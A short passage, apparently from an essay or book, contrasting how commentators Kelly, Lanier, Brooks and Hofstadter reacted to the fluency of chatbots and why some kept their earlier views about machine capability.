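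The same chatbots didn't move Kelly or Lanier in this way because their optimism had never depended on the mind being too complicated to copy. Kelly had expected capable machines since the 1990s, and he took comfort from their variety and from how slowly people adopt them. Better models haven't refuted either point. Lanier saw a fluent answer as evidence of how much human writing had gone into the machine. The fluency of language models stunned Rodney Brooks as it had Hofstadter, but Brooks, unlike Hofstadter, had a second argument that didn't depend on what chatbots could do, which was his doubts about robot hands.
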